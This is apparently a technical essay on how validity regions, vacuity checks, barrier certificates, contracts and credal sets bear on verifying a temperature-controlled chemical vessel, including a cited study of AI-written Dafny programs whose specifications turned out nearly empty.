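In this logic, x′ = f(x) & F means that x changes at the rate f(x) for any length of time, as long as the condition F, called the evolution domain, holds throughout. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) describes F as a continuous test, meaning that the evolution must stop before F becomes false. If F is false at the start, the equation has no runs. For a program α, the formula [α]P means that P is true after every run, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run.

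Let F be 20 ≤ x ≤ 60. The vessel's equation has no runs from 65 °C, so [x′ = f(x) & F] x < 90 is true, and so is the opposite claim, [x′ = f(x) & F] x ≥ 90. Both become false if angle brackets replace the square ones, because each claim then requires at least one run.

An evolution domain is appropriate when something in the world enforces the limit. Platzer gives the bouncing ball the domain x ≥ 0 because the ground stops it from falling any further. A domain such as t ≤ T can represent a clock that returns control to the software after at most T seconds. But nothing stops the vessel's temperature from passing 60 °C. If the engineers wrote their validity region as an evolution domain, KeYmaera X would treat the limit of their knowledge the same way it treats the ground under the ball.

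### How a faulty controller passes

Mitsch's *Recitation 5*, a set of course notes on cyber-physical systems, gives a deliberately absurd example of an unsafe controller with a valid safety claim. A moving point must not pass the position max, but its controller always sets the velocity to 1,000. The claim is valid because the evolution domain, x ≤ max, ends every run before the point passes max. Mitsch warns that "the real world just does not respect our evolution domain constraint".

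The vessel has an equivalent. Suppose a faulty controller heats by 10 degrees a step at every temperature and never cools. Leaving out the draughts, the claim is:

20 ≤ x ≤ 60 → [(u := 10; x′ = u & 20 ≤ x ≤ 60)*] x < 90

The star means that the controller and the physics take turns any number of times. The formula is valid because every run ends at 60 °C or below. A real vessel starting at 40 °C would reach 60 °C after two steps. The reaction would then add a further 4 degrees a step, and the vessel would reach 90 °C a little more than two steps later.

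This proof makes no use of the controller. *The Structure of Differential Invariants and Differential Cut Elimination* (2011) states the general rule that if the evolution domain lies inside the safe region, the safety claim holds trivially. It contrasts this with an aircraft model whose domain requires only that the air speed is not negative, which does not guarantee that two aircraft never collide. Validity regions are especially likely to make a safety claim trivial, because engineers rarely collect data close to an explosion, so the region where they trust their model will often lie well inside the safe region.

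Mitsch fixes this by also modeling the motion beyond the boundary, with a second equation whose domain is x ≥ max. The two domains must overlap at max, or no run could pass from one to the other. The proof for the absurd controller then fails, as it should. On the vessel, the same fix would expose the controller that always heats, but not the missing reaction. If the engineers replace their assumption with a default, simply extending their own equation above 60 °C, the model again predicts that the original controller cools a vessel at 65 °C.

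*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) identifies a less obvious version of this problem in a model of an automated car that must stop for a stationary obstacle. At each step the model may place the obstacle anywhere, provided the car still has room to brake. This assumption is sensible, because no controller could avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. The faulty controller checks only that the car will not reach the obstacle before the next decision, and ignores the distance the car will then need to brake.

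In the example, the car starts at rest, at a distance of 1 from the obstacle, and accelerates at 1.8 for one second. It is then 0.1 from the obstacle and needs a distance of 0.54 to stop at the assumed braking rate of 3. A real obstacle would stay where it was, and the car would hit it. In the model, the assumption that the car has room to brake applies again at the next step and removes every run in which the obstacle does not move. Only runs where the obstacle moves out of the way remain, so KeYmaera X proves the controller safe.

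### Checks for vacuous proofs

Engineers who verify computer hardware have dealt with vacuous proofs for decades. For example, a chip that never produces a request vacuously satisfies the common requirement that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites the experience of Beer and colleagues that typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always point to a real problem. But *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, refers to studies in which the people doing the verification did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem.

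*Bounded Loops* (2026) cites Kupferman and Vardi's definition, under which a true formula is vacuous if some part of it doesn't affect whether it is true. According to the paper, detection of vacuous formulas is now largely automatic for the temporal properties that hardware engineers use, but nothing equivalent exists for the commands and test suites that usually check the work of AI agents. In differential dynamic logic, the controller is part of the formula, so the definition applies there too. The claim about the vessel that always heats is vacuous in this sense because it would still be true if any other controller replaced the faulty one.

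An empty region needs a different check. If an engineer swaps the two limits and declares 60 ≤ x ≤ 20, no temperature satisfies the condition, so any claim that assumes the condition can be proved. A program can easily catch this mistake, but contradictions between several conditions are harder to find. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, check Lean proofs by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still compiles, it does not depend on what it was supposed to prove, most likely because its assumptions contradict one another.

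The main example concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral. A reference work lists the zeros in one part of the plane in order of absolute value. The Lean translation assumed instead that their real parts keep increasing, which is impossible for a list that includes all of them. Every language-model judge accepted the translation, and the proof compiled. Only the vacuity check revealed the contradiction. The checks are strict by design, and false alarms are common. In a collection of research-level mathematics, eight of the twelve statements that the vacuity check flagged had nothing wrong with them.

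Neither of the faulty proofs about the car and the vessel has contradictory assumptions, so a check for contradictions would miss both. An engineer could also use the angle brackets to require at least one run that ends safely, but Selvaraj and colleagues show that this isn't enough. In another of their models, an assumption about the ordinary driving software already keeps the car from reaching the obstacle. Safe runs exist, but the safety controller isn't needed to keep the car safe, so a useless one would pass.

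They therefore add two stronger conditions to the proof, both about the property that it maintains from step to step. First, some run without the safety controller must break that property, which shows that the controller is needed. Second, from every state with the property, the environment must be free to act unhelpfully, for example by leaving the obstacle where it is. Each faulty model violates one of these conditions. A corrected controller, which allows for the braking distance, satisfies both. The model of the vessel that always heats would also fail, because none of its actions can take the temperature out of D.

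*A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer, 2023) describes a method for finding such problems in the proof itself. The method labels each condition and program statement, records how the proof uses them, and lists the parts that an engineer could remove or loosen without invalidating the proof. In a parachute model, for example, the proof never uses the condition that the skydiver may keep falling with the parachute closed only above a height of 100. The analysis also shows when safety follows from the evolution domain alone. For the always-heating vessel, it would show that the proof depends on the 60 °C limit and not on the controller's actions.

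These checks become more important when AI writes the claims as well as the proofs. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used an existing method to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 programming tasks ten times each in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs made no formal promise about their result, and only 1.9 per cent made one that referred to a definition in the specification. For most of them, acceptance showed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. The method's instructions used run-time tests instead of formal promises, so the mistake is mainly in treating accepted programs as correct.

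Vempaty and colleagues propose a check that looks for a reference to the specification and takes less than ten milliseconds. It rejects some good programs whose guarantees are written out in full, and accepts empty guarantees that have a name. In one illustration, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a non-negative result. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0 and passes.

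Vacuity checks compare the parts of a formal statement with one another, so they can't detect a validity region that is consistent and affects the proof but has its boundary in the wrong place. Mei and Douglas report that a domain narrower than the original is a common error that their checks can miss. A region that is too wide can be more dangerous. If the vessel's reaction really starts at 52 °C, the declared region of 20 to 60 °C is too wide. The region still isn't empty, and the proof that the vessel stays inside it still depends on the controller, so the proof passes every check. But a real vessel that starts at 40 °C heats up to 90 °C.

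## First view: declare the region and prove that the system stays inside

Engineers can handle a model's limits by writing the validity region as a formula and having the verifier prove that the system never leaves it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for models based on physics. The proof then uses the model only where the engineers have declared it accurate, so a false prediction outside that region, such as one at 70 °C, can no longer affect the result.

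A formula is also easy to audit. A chemist who can't follow a proof thousands of lines long can still read "20 ≤ x ≤ 60" and object that the reaction starts at 52 °C. The engineers then change one number and run the verifier again. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar case for engineering in general. Designers often rely on hidden assumptions about parts that other people are building, and nobody can check the real parts against an unwritten assumption. Incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use, including missing boundary conditions, repeatedly send work back and forth between manufacturers and their suppliers.

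### An invariant inside the region

To prove that the vessel stays in D, the engineers look for an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves according to the model. The set from 20 to 57 °C is one:

- Below 55 °C the controller heats, and the temperature rises by 0 to 2 degrees. It cannot fall below 20 °C or reach 57 °C.
- From 55 to 57 °C the controller cools, and the temperature falls by 1 to 3 degrees. It lands between 52 and 56 °C.

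A vessel that starts in the set is therefore still there after one step, and so after any number of steps. Since the set lies inside D, the vessel never leaves D in the model.

The same reasoning applies to the real vessel. Its temperature starts in D, so its next temperature is one that the model allows, and all of those are in the invariant. The temperature is then still in D, where the model is accurate, so the argument repeats. The argument never uses a prediction for a temperature above 57 °C.

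The proof has a margin of 3 degrees at the upper end of D but none at the lower end, because at 20 °C the strongest draught exactly cancels the heating. If the model's error were half a degree larger, the temperature would still stay below 57.5 °C, but a vessel at 20 °C could cool to 19.5 °C and leave D. Leaving D this way would be harmless, but the proof would fail until the engineers extended D downwards or installed a stronger heater.

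The calculation also gives the controller settings that work. If the controller starts cooling at s °C, a cooling step can lower the temperature to s − 3, and a heating step can raise it almost to s + 2. So for any s from 23 to 58 °C, a vessel that starts between 20 °C and s + 2 stays in that range and inside D. If the chemist is right about 52 °C, the highest setting that works is 50 °C, and the current setting of 55 °C fails.

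### Barrier certificates

An invariant for a single temperature is easy to guess, but a system with many variables needs a systematic method. A barrier certificate describes the invariant set with a function B of the state that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every forbidden one. If no step the model allows takes B from 0 or below to above 0, the system never reaches a forbidden state. For the vessel, B(x) = (x − 20)(x − 57) works because it is positive only below 20 °C and above 57 °C.

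In *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2007) point out that this avoids computing the set of states the system can reach. For systems described by polynomials, a computer can construct B by convex optimisation, for which efficient algorithms exist. *PRoTECT* (2024) discusses a related software tool, FOSSIL, which proposes a function, searches for a state where the function fails the required conditions, and uses that counterexample to improve the next proposal.

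Ammann expects AI to do much of this searching. If a system is too complicated for anyone to write a certificate by hand, developers could train a neural network to serve as the certificate. ARIA's planned software would store each certificate with its world model and retrieve counterexamples when a certificate fails. If the proof for the vessel failed, the engineers could then see which temperature and draught took it out of D.

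### When an exit is possible but unlikely

Engineers can rarely rule out every way a real system might leave the region. Suppose a steam valve near the vessel sometimes opens by mistake, and the temperature can then jump to any value. The probability that the valve opens by mistake is at most one in a million in each step, whatever has happened before. Once the engineers add this to the model, neither D nor the set from 20 to 57 °C is still an invariant.

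They can still bound the probability of harm. A run that ends in harm either reaches it before leaving D, or leaves D at some point. Therefore:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm before exit) + P(exit)

This holds for the real system, whose probabilities nobody knows directly. Both events on the right depend only on what happens up to and including the step that leaves D. That step starts inside D, where the real system follows the model, so the verifier can compute both probabilities in the model, and the engineers don't need to know how the system behaves outside D. If the model returns credal sets, the verifier takes the highest value of each probability.

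For the vessel, the first term is 0, because the vessel cannot reach 90 °C without leaving D. The second term is at most one in a million per step, or 1 per cent over 10,000 steps. The probability of harm over those steps is therefore at most 1 per cent.

If a step lasts a minute, 10,000 steps take about a week. After a million steps, or almost two years, the bound reaches 100 per cent and is useless. If the valve opens with exactly the stated probability, the chance that it opens at least once in that time is 63 per cent. Issuing a new certificate every week wouldn't help, because the weekly risks still accumulate. The one-in-a-million figure is also one of the engineers' claims about the world, and they would need records of several million steps to support it.

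Adding up the chances of a disturbance works only if disturbances are very rare. Suppose a pump, instead of the valve, occasionally delivers warm liquid, so that w can be anything from −1 to +4 with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 in each step. Ten such events might occur in 10,000 steps, so counting each one as an exit gives no useful bound. However, a single event cannot take the vessel from its normal range out of D. If the vessel starts below 55 °C, it stays below 60 °C, and if it starts between 55 and 58 °C, it reaches at most 60 °C. It can leave D only if a second event occurs before it has cooled back to 58 °C.

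A probabilistic barrier certificate can take this into account. It is a function v that is at least 0 inside D and at least 1 outside. From any state in D, the average value of v after one step exceeds its current value by at most a small number β. The probability of leaving D within T steps from state x is then at most v(x) + βT. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) proves a more general version by working backwards from the last step. With no steps left, v(x) is at least 1 if the system is outside D and at least 0 otherwise, so it is an upper bound on the probability that the system has left D. Each additional step raises the bound by at most β.

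The following function works for the vessel with the faulty pump:

| Temperature | v | Highest possible average of v after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 58 °C | 0 | 0.000002 |
| Above 58 and up to 59 °C | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Above 59 and up to 60 °C | 0.002 | 0.001999 |
| Outside D | 1 | No condition |

In the first row, an event with probability 0.001 can lead to a state where v is at most 0.002, so the average is at most 0.000002. In the other two rows, the average does not exceed v, so β is 0.000002. A vessel that starts at 40 °C therefore has at most a 2 per cent probability of leaving D in 10,000 steps, and the checker only has to confirm the three averages to verify this.

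The exact probability would be lower. In principle, a computer can find it by the same backward calculation without the function v, but Chen and colleagues note that this is generally intractable for systems with many variables. They also show that the usual conditions on v are stricter than necessary for states outside the safe set, and replace them with weaker ones that give tighter bounds. Most practical systems cannot stay safe indefinitely, so Steinhardt and Tedrake extended the method to fixed periods in 2012, according to *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025).

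A reach-avoid guarantee adds a target, because a system can stay in D without doing anything useful. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) describes methods for finding the states from which a system reaches its target with at least a given probability while staying in a safe set. With the original model, the vessel's engineers couldn't get such a guarantee for heating from 20 to 50 °C, because the credal set allows the strongest draught to blow at every step, and then the vessel never warms up. They would first have to learn more about the draughts, for example how often strong ones occur.

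### The validity statement in Lean

A proof assistant can read the whole validity statement. In Lean 4, the version for the original vessel, without the valve or the faulty pump, could look like this:

```lean
def thermostat (x : ℚ) : ℚ := if x < 55 then 1 else -2

structure ValidityStatement where
  region   : Set ℚ          -- temperatures in °C
  error    : ℚ              -- degrees per step
  horizon  : ℕ              -- number of steps
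  policies : Set (ℚ → ℚ)    -- controllers covered
  evidence : List String    -- records of trials

def vessel : ValidityStatement where
  region   := {x | 20 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 60}
  error    := 1
  horizon  := 10000
  policies := {thermostat}
  evidence := ["trial log 17"]

def Accurate (v : ValidityStatement) (c : ℚ → ℚ)
    (temp : ℕ → ℚ) : Prop :=
  c ∈ v.policies → ∀ t < v.horizon, temp t ∈ v.region →
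    |temp (t + 1) - (temp t + c (temp t))| ≤ v.error

def Safe : Prop :=
  ∀ temp : ℕ → ℚ, 20 ≤ temp 0 → temp 0 ≤ 57 →
    Accurate vessel thermostat temp →
    ∀ t ≤ vessel.horizon, temp t < 90
```

ℚ stands for the rational numbers, ℕ for the natural numbers, and `temp t` for the temperature of the real vessel at step t. `Accurate` uses the first four fields to state the engineers' claim about how the real vessel behaves. Lean cannot establish this claim, so `Safe` includes it as a condition. Lean can then check a proof of `Safe`, which uses the invariant from 20 to 57 °C.

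`Accurate` covers only steps that start in D, so a proof can't use the model's predictions elsewhere. `Safe` would become impossible to prove if the engineers allowed a start at 65 °C or used a controller that `policies` doesn't list. Lean treats the evidence as plain text, however, so it would accept "none" as well as "trial log 17".

### Contracts

Engineers already use a similar structure, called a contract, to divide work between teams and companies. Benveniste and colleagues define a contract by the set of environments in which a component may operate and the set of components that do the job correctly there. The most direct way to write a contract is as an assumption A, which the environment must satisfy, and a guarantee G, which the component must satisfy whenever A holds.

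A model's validity statement fits this form, with the region, time span and policies as the assumption and the error bound as the guarantee. One contract can replace another if its assumption is no stronger and its guarantee is no weaker, a relation called refinement. If new trials show that the vessel's model is accurate from 10 to 80 °C with the same error, the new statement refines the old one and every existing proof remains valid. If they show that it is accurate only from 20 to 50 °C, the engineers have to recheck each proof.

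*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) formalises contracts in Coq, another proof assistant. Its contract is a record with two fields, A and G, much like the Lean structure above. The paper proves that its rules for refining and combining contracts agree with the general theory. A state outside A satisfies the contract whether or not G holds, which is vacuous truth again. Something else therefore has to guarantee A, and for the vessel the controller must do it.

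This division also settles who is responsible for a failure. If the controller lets the temperature rise to 63 °C when the model was accurate up to 60 °C, the controller is at fault. If the prediction is wrong by 3 degrees at 45 °C, the model is at fault. Benveniste and colleagues regard contracts as a technical counterpart to the legal agreements between a manufacturer and its suppliers. According to Ammann, an organisation that receives a proof from another also needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. For the same reason, a validity statement would need to identify the exact version of the model.

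### Joining two models

When one model's output is another model's input, the output has to fall inside the second model's region. Suppose a refrigeration unit cools the vessel, and its manufacturer supplies a model that is valid for loads up to 40 kW. When the vessel is at x °C, the load is (x − 10) kW. The load therefore reaches 40 kW at 50 °C, and the two models together are valid only from 20 to 50 °C.

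The old proof fails for this smaller region because the controller is still heating at 54 °C, where the load is already 44 kW. Moving the switching temperature from 55 to 48 °C restores the proof. Below 48 °C the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees and stays under 50 °C, and from 48 to 50 °C it falls, so the set from 20 to 50 °C is now an invariant. If the engineers know the load only to within 1 kW, the joint region ends at 49 °C and the controller has to switch at 47 °C.

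In general, the joint region consists of the states that lie in the first model's region and produce an output in the second model's region. Adding a model can shrink this region but not enlarge it. The vessel now runs below 50 °C, and if the process needs 55 °C, the engineers must test the refrigeration unit at higher loads or buy a larger one. If a third model, of how the liquid is stirred, is valid only above 52 °C, the joint region is empty. Programs don't necessarily detect an empty region. Kastenbaum and colleagues warn that their rule for combining contracts doesn't check whether any environment or component could satisfy the combined contract.

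Exit probabilities add up too. If the system has at most a 1 per cent chance of leaving each of 30 models' regions, its chance of leaving at least one is at most 30 per cent, whether or not the exits are independent. To keep the total for 100 models at 1 per cent, the engineers can allow an average of only 0.01 per cent per model.

When the system is verified in pieces, a change in one place doesn't invalidate every proof. If the switching temperature changes, the verifier has to check the vessel's invariant again, but a proof about the refrigeration unit at loads of up to 40 kW still holds. In its April 2024 call, ARIA asked that small changes to a component require only small changes to the certificates.

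### Circular assumptions

The proof for the vessel proceeds one time step at a time. The starting temperature is known to be in D. Whenever the temperature is in D, the model is accurate for the change to the next step, which puts the next temperature in D as well. Although the model's accuracy and the temperature staying in D depend on each other, the proof isn't circular, because it uses the model's accuracy at one step only to show that the temperature is in D at the next.

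The argument fails without this delay. Suppose the vessel's supplier promises that the temperature is in range whenever the cooling load is, and the cooler's supplier promises that the cooling load is in range whenever the temperature is. Both suppliers have kept their promises even if both quantities go out of range at the same moment.

*Contract Theories*, a set of slides by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), describes circular reasoning as the main issue when researchers began using contracts to verify systems piece by piece. The slides also give a rule for combining two contracts, with assumptions A₁ and A₂ and guarantees G₁ and G₂. The rule first widens each guarantee to include every case in which its own assumption fails. The combined contract then has the guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂ and the assumption (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), where ∩ means "and", ∪ means "or" and ¬ means "not". This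 combined assumption is the weakest one that, together with either component's guarantee, implies the other component's assumption.

For the two suppliers, the combined assumption is that the temperature and the load are not both out of range. The rule does not exclude the case where both are, so somebody still has to show that it cannot happen, for example with an argument from one step to the next.

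Capucci and Myers build the delay into their definition of a component. An input affects only the next state, so any loop takes at least one step to complete. Their rule for connecting certified components requires that the components' guarantees, together with the assumption of the whole system, imply each component's assumption. These guarantees must also imply the guarantee of the whole system.

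For the vessel and the refrigeration unit, the first part includes showing that a temperature of at most 50 °C implies a load of at most 40 kW. This is a small calculation about the connection and doesn't require analysing the two machines together.

### Feedback and Lyapunov functions

Capucci and Myers extend the same approach to systems that change continuously, where engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function. This is a function φ that measures how far a system is from its desired state. It is 0 there and positive everywhere else. For a system with an input a, the function has to satisfy:

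dφ/dt ≤ α(a) − κ(φ)

The term α(a) bounds how much the input can push the system away, and κ(φ) is the system's recovery rate, which increases with the distance. In this version of a certificate, the conditions on states, inputs and observations return numbers instead of "true" or "false".

A Lyapunov function also provides invariants. If κ(c) is at least as large as α(a) for every allowed input a, then φ stays at or below c once it is there. The set of states where φ is at most c is therefore an invariant, and the engineers can choose c so that this set fits inside D. A larger c allows the system to reach more states but may extend the set beyond the region where the model is valid.

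Feedback can destroy stability even if every component is stable on its own. Suppose two vessels warm each other, and φ₁ and φ₂ measure their distances from the desired temperature. The certificates establish that:

dφ₁/dt ≤ −φ₁ + kφ₂ and dφ₂/dt ≤ −φ₂ + kφ₁

where k is the strength of the connection. Adding the two inequalities gives:

d(φ₁ + φ₂)/dt ≤ −(1 − k)(φ₁ + φ₂)

The total distance shrinks if k is 0.3, but if k is 1.2, the inequality allows it to grow, and the proof fails even though both individual certificates are still correct.

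Capucci and Myers assign each connection a quantity called slack. In this example the slack is kφ, the part of the recovery that the feedback uses up. When engineers combine connections, they add the slacks, and the total must leave enough recovery for the whole system to return to its desired state. A validity statement for a component in a feedback loop must therefore limit both the range of the component's inputs and how strongly its surroundings react to it.

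### Range checks in existing modelling languages

Simulation software already includes simple versions of a declared region. In Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems, an author can give a variable a minimum and a maximum. The author can also add an assertion, a condition that the simulation program tests as it runs, stopping or printing a warning if the condition fails. Modelica's standard library uses assertions to keep some fluid models within the temperature range they were designed for.

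The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a standard for exchanging models between simulation programs, lets authors list a minimum and a maximum for numerical variables in a file that accompanies the model. Another program can read these limits without running the model. However, separate limits for each variable can't express a combined condition, such as a maximum temperature that depends on the pressure.

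Neither feature records how large the model's error is within the limits or which trials support those limits. The checks also apply to only one simulation at a time. Even after a thousand runs of the vessel without a failed assertion, some other sequence of draughts could still take it past 60 °C. A verifier could use the same limits as its specification and try to prove that no sequence takes the vessel outside them.

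## Second view: state the model's uncertainty instead of a boundary

On the second view, engineers should drop the boundary and have the model return a wider range of predictions wherever they know less. The verifier takes the worst case in that range, so the guarantee weakens as the system moves into conditions with less evidence. Few models fail suddenly at a boundary, yet a declared region treats the vessel's model as reliable at 59.9 °C and useless at 60.1 °C. The approximation sin x ≈ x gets slightly worse with every degree, and whether its range ends at 14 or 31 degrees depends only on the chosen tolerance.

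For the vessel, the engineers could allow a disturbance of up to 1 degree at temperatures up to 50 °C, and a tenth of a degree more for every degree above 50 °C. The maximum disturbance is then 1.5 degrees at 55 °C and 2 degrees at 60 °C. The controller cools by 2 degrees a step, so below 60 °C a cooling step lowers the temperature even in the worst case, and the set from 20 to 57.5 °C is an invariant. The 60 °C limit here follows from the calculation rather than from a declaration by the engineers, and it would move to 70 °C if the controller cooled by 3 degrees a step.

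That last result is wrong for the real vessel. With the stronger controller, the model predicts that a vessel at 65 °C cools by at least half a degree a step. But the reaction adds 4 degrees, so the temperature stays the same or rises by up to 2 degrees. An allowance that grows gradually works for approximations that get gradually worse, but this reaction starts at a threshold. The engineers can't tell from the model whether its errors will grow gradually or start suddenly.

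### The chance of an error at each step

A single number can also express how unreliable a model is. In the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, which Dalrymple and colleagues give in a footnote, that number is ε, an upper limit on the chance of an error in a step, given no earlier errors.

The condition on history matters because the formula multiplies the probability that the model is right at step 1 by the probability that it is right at step 2 given that it was right at step 1, and so on. A limit on each step taken separately is not enough. Suppose the model will fail at exactly one of 10,000 steps, each equally likely. The chance of failure at any given step is 0.0001, but the probability of 10,000 correct steps is 0, whereas the formula would give 0.368. Without the condition on history, the engineers can only add up the risks, which guarantees a probability of at least 1 − nε that all n steps are correct.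 For ε = 0.0001, this is 0.9 after 1,000 steps, almost the same as the formula's 0.905, but 0 after 10,000 steps.

An ε that varies with the state describes how the model's reliability changes. Suppose the chance of an error per step is at most one in a million below 50 °C and one in 10,000 from 50 to 57 °C. The current controller repeatedly lets the vessel enter the upper range, so the engineers can only use the larger bound, which gives a guarantee of 0.368 over 10,000 steps. If they lower the switching temperature to 48 °C, a vessel that starts below 50 °C stays there, and the guarantee rises to 0.990. With a declared region of 20 to 60 °C instead, both controllers would pass.

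### What a credal set adds outside the region

Unlike the error probability ε, a credal set limits how wrong the model can be when it fails, because it contains only the distributions that the engineers consider possible. If they know nothing about temperatures above 60 °C, the set for those temperatures contains every distribution.

In that extreme case, if no single step leads from the region D to 90 °C, the worst-case probability of harm within k + 1 steps again equals the worst-case probability of leaving D within k steps. This is because both are 1 outside D, both are 0 inside D for k = 0, and each further step replaces both by the highest average of their previous values over the next temperatures that the model allows. For the vessel with the faulty pump, the 2 per cent bound on the probability of leaving D within 10,000 steps is therefore also a bound on the probability of harm within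 10,001 steps.

Partial knowledge of what happens outside D improves on this. If the temperature there changes by at most 5 degrees a step, harm within five steps is impossible from any state at or below 64 °C. With the faulty pump, the vessel is at most 62 °C when it leaves D, so harm is at least six steps away at that point.

The engineers might also believe that above 60 °C each step cools the vessel by at least 1 degree with a probability of at least 0.9, whatever has happened before. The function v(x) = 1.2ˣ⁻⁹⁰, which equals 1 at 90 °C, then serves as a certificate. A rise of 5 degrees multiplies v by 2.49 and a fall of 1 degree multiplies it by 0.83, so on average each step multiplies it by at most 0.1 × 2.49 + 0.9 × 0.83, which is just under 1. Since v does not grow on average, the probability that a vessel at 62 °C reaches 90 °C before it returns to 60 °C or below is at most v(62),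 or 0.6 per cent. Without any knowledge about temperatures outside D, the bound was 100 per cent.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) presents a programming language for such calculations, in which a programmer can give a probability as an interval. In one example, a robot's move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. For two moves, the program checks the four combinations of extreme values and finds that the chance of both succeeding is between 0.36 and 0.81. In its April 2024 call, ARIA described credal sets as "an elegant baseline" for combining probability with nondeterminism, and asked for a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every model in the set.

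### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Its performance guarantees usually assume realizability, meaning that one hypothesis on the list is exactly true. The real world contains the learner and other things at least as complex, so no list that a learner can compute with will include a full description of the world. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical framework for learning without realizability. Vanessa Kosoy, who originated most of it, explained the motivation in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021).

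Infra-Bayesian hypotheses describe only part of the world. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, give the example "every other bit is a 0", which leaves the remaining bits open. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions with that property. "Between 20 and 60 °C, the next temperature is within 1 degree of x + u" is a hypothesis of the same kind, and it contains the region and error bound of the vessel's validity statement. The agent picks the policy whose worst result over the set is best. It can also give prior weights to several such hypotheses and learn which ones hold.

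Learning turns out to need more than sets of distributions. In another example from Diffractor and Kosoy, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them:

| Environment | Coin shows tails | Coin shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Earns 1 for "tails", 0 for "heads" | Earns 1 for "heads", 0 for "tails" |
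| Reverse heads | Earns 0.5 either way | Earns 1 for "tails", 0 for "heads" |

If the agent always says "tails", it earns 0.5 on average in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. If it names the side it sees, it earns 1 in the first but only 0.25 in the second. Always saying "tails" has the better worst case, 0.5 rather than 0.25. But if the coin shows heads and the agent considers only what it can still earn, each answer earns 0 in one of the environments, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

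Infra-Bayesianism solves this by attaching two numbers, λ and b, to each distribution μ. The value of a reward function f becomes λE(f) + b, where E(f) is the average of f under μ, λ is the probability μ gave to the agent's observations, and b is what the agent would have earned on average in the cases those observations ruled out. Here λ is 0.5, and b is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The worst cases are again 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads". A controller that revises its plan after every measurement would need similar bookkeeping, because otherwise it could abandon the plan its certificate covers.

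Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their main test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options that give a reward with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the option with the better rewards occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The Bayesian agents needed to assign a probability to being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one.

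| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret is the reward an agent forgoes compared with the best policy for the world it is in. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a bad prior caused, but in mostly safe worlds its caution gave it about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent. The experiment provides little evidence about hazards that nobody listed, because even the Bayesian agent with the bad prior had risky worlds on its list but gave them too low a probability. The infra-Bayesian agent also handles only problems in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next, so it could not yet control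 the vessel, whose temperature carries over.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that an agent that judges actions by their average outcome under the worst model will still accept a known, severe risk if that average is good enough. Such an agent might run the vessel despite a 1 per cent chance of an explosion because production is so profitable. A specification that directly limits the probability of harm rules this out.

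### Harm bounds from a Bayesian posterior

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Bayesian list of complete theories but uses it more cautiously. It assumes that one unknown theory on the list is right. A majority vote among the theories can miss a danger that only the right one predicts, but the highest harm probability that any of them predicts is always at least as high as the true one. Before taking this maximum, the method removes theories that fit the data too badly to be plausible.

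The method ranks the theories by posterior probability, which is their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. It then estimates the probability that an action causes harm as the highest value that any remaining theory gives. Let P(i*) be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the chance of failure that the engineers accept. If α is less than δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at every time.

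The proof relies on the average of 1 divided by the true theory's posterior never increasing, even though data can lower that posterior for a while. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never drops below δP(i*). In that case the true theory always stays on the list, because δP(i*) is more than α and the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1.

The bound requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one with a positive prior. The observations don't have to be independent, which matters because a controller's actions influence what it observes next. A simpler version for independent data needs no α, but it holds only after some number of observations that nobody knows in advance.

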